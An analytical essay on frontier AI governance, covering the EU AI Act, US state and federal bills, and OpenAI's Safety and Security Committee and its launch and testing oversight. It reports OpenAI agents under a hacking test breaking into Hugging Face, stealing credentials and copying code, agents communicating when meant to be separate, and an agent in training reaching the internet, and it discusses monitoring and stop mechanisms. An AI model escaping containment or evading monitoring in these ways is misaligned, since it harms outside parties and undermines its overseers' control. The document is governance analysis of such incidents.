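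Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. On a plain reading, the Act does not apply to an unreleased model in a laboratory, even if the laboratory is not secure.

The text also supports the opposite view, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if it began on launch day. Article 2(8) gives weaker support. It excludes testing in "real world conditions" from the exemption, which might seem to cover a break-in at a real company, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the break-ins.

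One way to reconcile the two articles is to treat the exemption as temporary. A developer could experiment freely with models it never releases, but once it put a model on the European market, it would have to account for how it developed that model. Models already on sale when the company tested them would not be exempt. If the lawyers' broader reading prevails, the Commission could examine the result of a launch review but little of the process, and a company could avoid the safety rules for its most dangerous model by using it only internally.

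Three American states address internal use directly. California requires large developers to regularly send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and New York and Illinois will require the same. Under all three laws, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so developers may not have to report an escape that hurts nobody. However, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

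### The bills before Congress

In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), but Washington later turned against such rules. The idea had returned by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

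The risks that would justify a block are mostly those on California's list. The July version of the last bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), kept the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but added help with a "cyber weapon" to the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which would cover the gang in the example above. It also counted any loss of control as a critical incident, even if nobody was hurt. Under the bill, protections were adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a regulator could have accepted a real chance of disaster from a useful enough model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, called it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached", referring to its emergency authority.

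Besides assessing finished models, SAFE would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in charge of AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI development. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

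Unlike an earlier Senate draft, none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block releases, in exchange for overriding state AI laws.

In February 2026 Schiff and Senator John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act, a copyright bill. Before releasing a new generative model, a developer would have to send the Register of Copyrights a detailed summary of the copyrighted works used to train it (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The developer would only have to file this notice about the works, whereas Schiff's other bill would require the developer of a powerful model to get a regulator's permission because of what the model could do.

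## OpenAI's board committee and the meaning of "safety and security"

In October 2025, California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on the condition that a committee of its nonprofit board could halt the release of a model. California's attorney general helped secure this condition, although the state's frontier AI law does not let the state itself stop a launch. The committee's authority covers "safety and security", and what those words mean depends partly on what the committee chooses to discuss.

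### From advice to the power to delay

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, six months after it had dismissed Altman and taken him back. According to OpenAI (2024), directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of security and of the Preparedness team. The SSC could only make recommendations to the full board, and it had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and propose improvements.

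With those members, the SSC was likely to know what the company was about to release, whereas the directors had learned of ChatGPT from social media in 2022. But it was poorly suited to checking the chief executive, because he would have helped judge his own launches.

OpenAI changed the committee's membership in September, after the 90-day review. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June, but Altman was no longer a member. The company's leaders would brief the SSC on safety tests for major releases, and the SSC, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were resolved. The SSC had already examined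 the criteria and test results that OpenAI used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch.

The Safety and Security Committee's oversight depended heavily on what counted as a major release. The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, probably didn't count, since OpenAI had not planned to announce it. If leaders briefed the committee only on big new models, the committee may have learned about that update from the news.

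OpenAI also promised a framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the SSC would approve. The Preparedness Framework that followed in April 2025 has criteria for three kinds of catastrophe, though one of them, "sufficiently minimize", is loose. OpenAI does not appear to have published similar launch criteria for bias or a model's effect on its users.

### What the attorneys general required

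OpenAI began as a Delaware charity whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's oversight of it. Directors of such a company ordinarily balance its purpose against shareholders' interests. State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people they are meant to help, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

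Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and on 28 October 2025 they allowed a revised recapitalization plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in return, several of which directly concern launches.

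| Commitment | What it means for a launch |
| --- | --- |
| On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission | They may not weigh a risk against shareholders' profits |
| The SSC stays in the nonprofit and oversees safety practices in both development and deployment | Its remit begins before a model is ready for release |
| The SSC can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even where risk thresholds would permit it | It does not need a failed test to justify a stop |
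| The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may attend the company's board meetings and receives its directors' information | The chair has no duty to shareholders and should hear what the directors hear |

Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that had fought the original restructuring plan, says in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that shareholders can remove some of the company's directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders can't remove Kolter this way because he isn't on the company's board.

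The rule about profits is stricter than anything in the other companies' frameworks. Suppose a launch would bring in $200 million in its first month, and a tester finds a risk that would take a month to fix. An ordinary company's directors could weigh the money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the money.

But directors can still consider arguments that lead to the same result. A director could argue that waiting would harm humanity, either by reducing the revenue that pays for safety research or by giving the lead to a less careful rival. The rule does not exclude these arguments, because they are about the mission. Anthropic, which had no such rule, used a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

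The power to override thresholds may matter more. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for persuasion, bias or flattery, so a model can do very badly on all three and still comply. Under the October terms, the SSC could still hold that model back. An employee who wanted the SSC to act would not have to show that anyone had broken a rule. But the SSC has no duty to use this power, so it could never consider those harms and still comply with these terms, at least as long as its members are acting for the mission.

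### A definition that depends on the agenda

The attorneys general defined safety and security issues partly by who handles them. Not For Private Gain's statement quotes a definition that includes "all actions and decisions of the members of the Safety and Security Committee". Read literally, this makes any subject the committee acts on a safety and security issue.

For example, a new version of ChatGPT might raise daily use by 3% and leave some users emotionally dependent on it. If the SSC decides to examine the dependence, its decision is a safety and security issue, and the company's directors must ignore the value of the extra use. If the SSC never takes it up, managers can treat the same harm, with the same evidence, as a matter of product quality, and the directors can balance it against the revenue.

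A handful of part-time directors could therefore make the scope very wide or very narrow. Putting unequal loan advice or sexual imagery on the agenda would bring those topics in, and perhaps even copyright could be added, though that would be hard to justify. The directors could also spend every meeting on cyberattacks. The word "include" leaves room to argue that something is a safety issue in the ordinary sense even if the SSC has never discussed it, but someone would have to win that argument, probably against the company's lawyers.

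The quoted words also fit a narrower reading. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone also sit on the company's board, where they ordinarily have to consider shareholders' interests. The attorneys general may have wanted only to make clear that members must disregard those interests when acting for the SSC. The clause would then be about how members decide, and would do much less to settle what the other directors must treat as safety.

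Other terms may limit the SSC's authority. Its powers must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and Not For Private Gain says that a September 2024 document, which OpenAI has not published, apparently describes them. If the SSC had never dealt with bias before October 2025, a lawyer for the company could argue that it can't start now. Outsiders can't judge that argument without knowing what the SSC did before then.

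The agreements separately commit OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, which shows that the attorneys general cared about more than catastrophes. It is less clear whether they saw teenagers' safety as part of the SSC's job or added the commitment because they doubted that the SSC would cover it.

Kolter has said publicly that the effect of chatbots on people's mental health needs attention as a safety matter. Since he chairs the SSC, this is fairly good evidence that the subject can reach the committee's agenda. But his view does not bind a successor, and a worried employee can't tell from it how bad a result has to be before the SSC will act.

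A new member, Paul Christiano, may push the agenda the other way. He joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. While at OpenAI, he helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, but warned that these figures were only a rough statement of his beliefs. He added that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

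Somebody who believes this has good reason to focus the SSC's limited time on loss of control, and if he is even roughly right, time spent on flattery would be better spent there. But under the attorneys general's definition, the members' priorities may also affect which decisions the company's directors can make with profit in mind. Christiano is an excellent choice for overseeing the gravest risks, but his appointment gives little indication of whether anyone will oversee the smaller ones.

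### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also held up launches on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony from the trial transcript in a September report on how far OpenAI had kept to the agreements.

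Kolter was speaking under oath about his own committee, so there is little reason to doubt the number. Two formal requests in about 20 months as chair could mean that staff fixed most problems before he saw them, or that the SSC rarely objected. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the SSC's authority, or that the delays were too short to be worth an argument.

If the SSC can delay a launch by requesting data, then launches wait for it to finish its review. This is a stronger power than a right to object, because an overworked committee that can only object lets a model through by saying nothing. The terms seem to provide for both. The SSC can require a halt, and Not For Private Gain says it also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract.

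Kolter's quoted testimony does not show what the SSC counts as safety, because he did not name the models, give the dates or length of the delays, or describe the risks. Both formal requests could have been about biological weapons, or one could have been about distressed users. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of this private, because a detailed account of a weakness in a filter could help an attacker. It could still publish the type of harm and the length of each delay, which would show employees what kind of concern the SSC takes seriously without helping anyone make a weapon.

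### The critique of September 2026

Not For Private Gain's report focuses on such gaps. Its five signatories work at two groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they rated the commitment on halting releases as "compliant" because of Kolter's testimony and presumed that OpenAI was keeping several other commitments. Most of their complaints were about whether the SSC could do its job.

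OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders do not know which company actions need approval from its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The report asks OpenAI to publish the relevant contract language and the board resolution that sets out the SSC's authority. It also asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. This contract is a good test of the SSC's scope because it was not a model launch but could affect safety more than most launches do.

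The second complaint was about staff. The SSC's members are all part-time directors, and the signatories found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and it had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

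The SSC may have help even though there is no public evidence of it. The agreements give the nonprofit access to the company's models, research and employees, so Kolter can question the people who ran the tests. But those people work for the executives who want to launch. A member who suspects that a Capabilities Report is too optimistic needs someone else to read it. Two or three analysts would cost little compared with the $1 billion or more that the nonprofit planned to spend in a year.

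The third complaint was that the two boards had almost the same members. In early September, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By the signatories' count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be profiled on its website.

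OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 at least one director besides the SSC's chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment came soon after the critique, seven weeks before the deadline. His statement mentions only the nonprofit's board, so he may well be that director. Even then, nine people would serve on both boards, and the nonprofit would be relying on them to supervise their own work as company directors. They must attend yearly training on how to keep the two roles apart, which is sensible, but they can't forget the company's growth plan when they act for the nonprofit.

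The nonprofit has a financial interest too. At the restructuring, its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that this interest might bias the SSC towards speed. The ban on considering shareholders' profits does not fully solve the problem, because the nonprofit would spend its gains on the mission, so a director could sincerely believe that a faster launch means more money for curing diseases.

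The September report also called OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework, and pointed out that California can penalise OpenAI only for breaking the newer one. For example, the Preparedness Framework covers models that employees use internally, while the newer document mostly covers models released outside the company. When OpenAI published the newer document, it said its internal practices went beyond what the law required. The report and OpenAI can both be right, because a company writing a document for regulators has a reason to leave out promises it might break, even if it intends to keep them.

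The Preparedness Framework was 17 months old by then, although OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year. It still did not mention that the SSC belonged to the nonprofit or could halt a launch that met the thresholds. The power to halt such a launch was the one most useful to an employee whose concern the framework did not list, but an employee who read only the framework would not learn about it.

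OpenAI could answer many of these questions in the public report on its mission that the agreements require at least once a year. When the critique appeared, no report had come out yet, but the first was due soon. Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta can ask what the two delays were about without waiting for the report, because OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet their offices at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. They can also take the nonprofit's directors to court if the SSC, for commercial reasons, fails to stop a dangerous release.

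### Is testing an unreleased model a safety decision?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Around 700 AI agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) took more than 17,000 actions in the attack over a weekend. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also got into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

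OpenAI's staff had faced several choices before the break-in, according to the timeline in the September report.

| When | What happened at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| May | A team noticed that agents meant to work separately were communicating, but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
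| 4 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server, which staff then repaired |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |

None of these was a launch decision. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, would therefore have been useless.

Other parts of the agreements seem to apply to testing. The SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and testing a model is surely part of developing it. The SSC can also require protective measures "up to and including" halting a release, so it would be odd if it could not order the milder step of stopping a test for a week. The rule on profits covers safety and security issues related to OpenAI and its technology, with no mention of customers.

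OpenAI's own rules support the same conclusion for the most dangerous models. The OpenAI Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that tests are never a safety matter. But the requirement applies only once someone has rated the model Critical, and testers have to run the model to determine that. A research model that nobody intends to sell may also go a long time without a rating.

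The rule about profits has a different weakness. It governs what the company's directors may consider, but staff responders let the test continue on 27 June. Directors can't weigh profit against the mission when they never hear about a test. So even if testing is a safety and security issue under the agreements, the rule would have changed nothing in June unless somebody had told the board.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had heard of the earlier failures, but it argued that the hack was foreseeable. It rated OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. That seems too harsh on this evidence. The timeline shows that staff misjudged a danger and that monitors that should have helped were not running on the tests, but people can make such mistakes without thinking about shareholders. Showing a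 breach would require evidence that a director knew of the risk and let money influence the decision.

There is also a strong case for keeping the SSC out of routine testing. OpenAI runs too many tests for five part-time directors to approve one by one. A test of hacking ability is itself a safety measure, because it shows the company when a model needs stronger safeguards. If every such test needed the committee's permission, staff would run fewer of them. The SSC could reasonably decide in advance which tests are dangerous enough to need special containment, and require staff to tell it when containment fails. Under that rule, it would have heard about the problem in May or June, when there was still time to act.

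After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation, so the company accepts that the SSC has a role after a test fails. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. It also notes that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano joined, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about Kolter's view of its approach to safety. The public therefore does not know what Kolter thought of the most serious safety failure of his time in charge of the SSC.

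### The pauses of August to October

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the following months. It announced the first stop, a two-week halt, on 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. Its largest planned run had also been on hold, and the company restarted it on 28 August.

The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection.

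The monitoring had clearly improved since July, when OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents. Staff responded more slowly than the company's August rule seems to allow, which gives them 30 minutes to show that a critical alarm is false. Perhaps they did not class this alarm as critical, or the rule was not yet fully in force. If neither is true, they took about five times as long as they should have.

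These pauses set OpenAI back more than most launch delays would, because they held up models it was still building, before there was a product to block. The public accounts describe them as the company's decisions and do not specify whether the SSC asked for either one. If it did, it has used its authority over development much more forcefully than the two delays in Kolter's testimony suggest. If executives acted alone, the pauses show that they were willing to stop, which is encouraging, but do not show what would happen if they were unwilling.

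On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move part of the launch review to long before launch and give the SSC documentation to read while a model was still in training. However, the proposal concerned training runs, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

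### Review before employees use a model

OpenAI's rules of 18 November require a safety review both before employees use a model and before its public release. The earlier review makes the bigger change to who is protected, because a model with internet access can harm people who have never used an OpenAI product.

日本時事新聞 describes what each stage involves.

| Stage | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
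| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model |
| Use by employees | Alignment, misuse filters, and monitoring of everything the model does | More alignment and safety tests, outside testing for the most capable models, and a review of alarms raised during employees' use |
| Public release | Alignment, misuse filters, and investigation of suspicious accounts | None, since this is the last stage |

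Some tests run before employees use a new model check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' past coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. Employees get the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. This makes sense because an employee, or someone who steals an employee's password, could also misuse the model.

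The harms in these checks are mostly the ones on OpenAI's short list, plus misalignment. The news report describes no tests for bias or emotional dependence before employees use a model. Omitting those tests is easier to defend at this stage than in the review before a public launch. The main danger from a model inside the company is what it might do to the company's systems, and a few thousand employees are a poor sample for learning how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager.

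OpenAI also built a central control system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay comes from a technical check that the company is trying to shorten. Because 35 seconds is so much shorter than the two and a half hours in September, the time a person takes to decide is now by far the larger part of the delay, and the faster system helps only if the people on call feel free to use it.

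Under the rules, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may help check decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. OpenAI has therefore accepted that the SSC's oversight covers research and testing, which the Hugging Face incident had left in doubt. OpenAI wrote these rules itself and can change them, so they do not settle what the attorneys general's agreements mean. They may still have a legal effect, because once SSC members start making decisions about how staff test unreleased models, those decisions fall within the definition of safety and security issues.

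There is still a gap because a model takes many tests before the review that lets it leave the research stage, including some designed to bring out its most dangerous abilities. The models that attacked Hugging Face were at that stage, so a review before employees' use would have come too late to prevent the attack. To guard against a repeat, OpenAI relies on isolating and monitoring the models during testing.

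Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publicly disclose an incident, whether or not it caused harm. If people disagree, the SAG decides. The company's leadership appoints the SAG's members, so an employee who wants to disclose an embarrassing failure has to convince colleagues who depend on the executives it would embarrass. The SSC would be a better judge of these disputes, which should be rare enough for part-time directors to handle. It would also learn about failures it might not otherwise have heard of.
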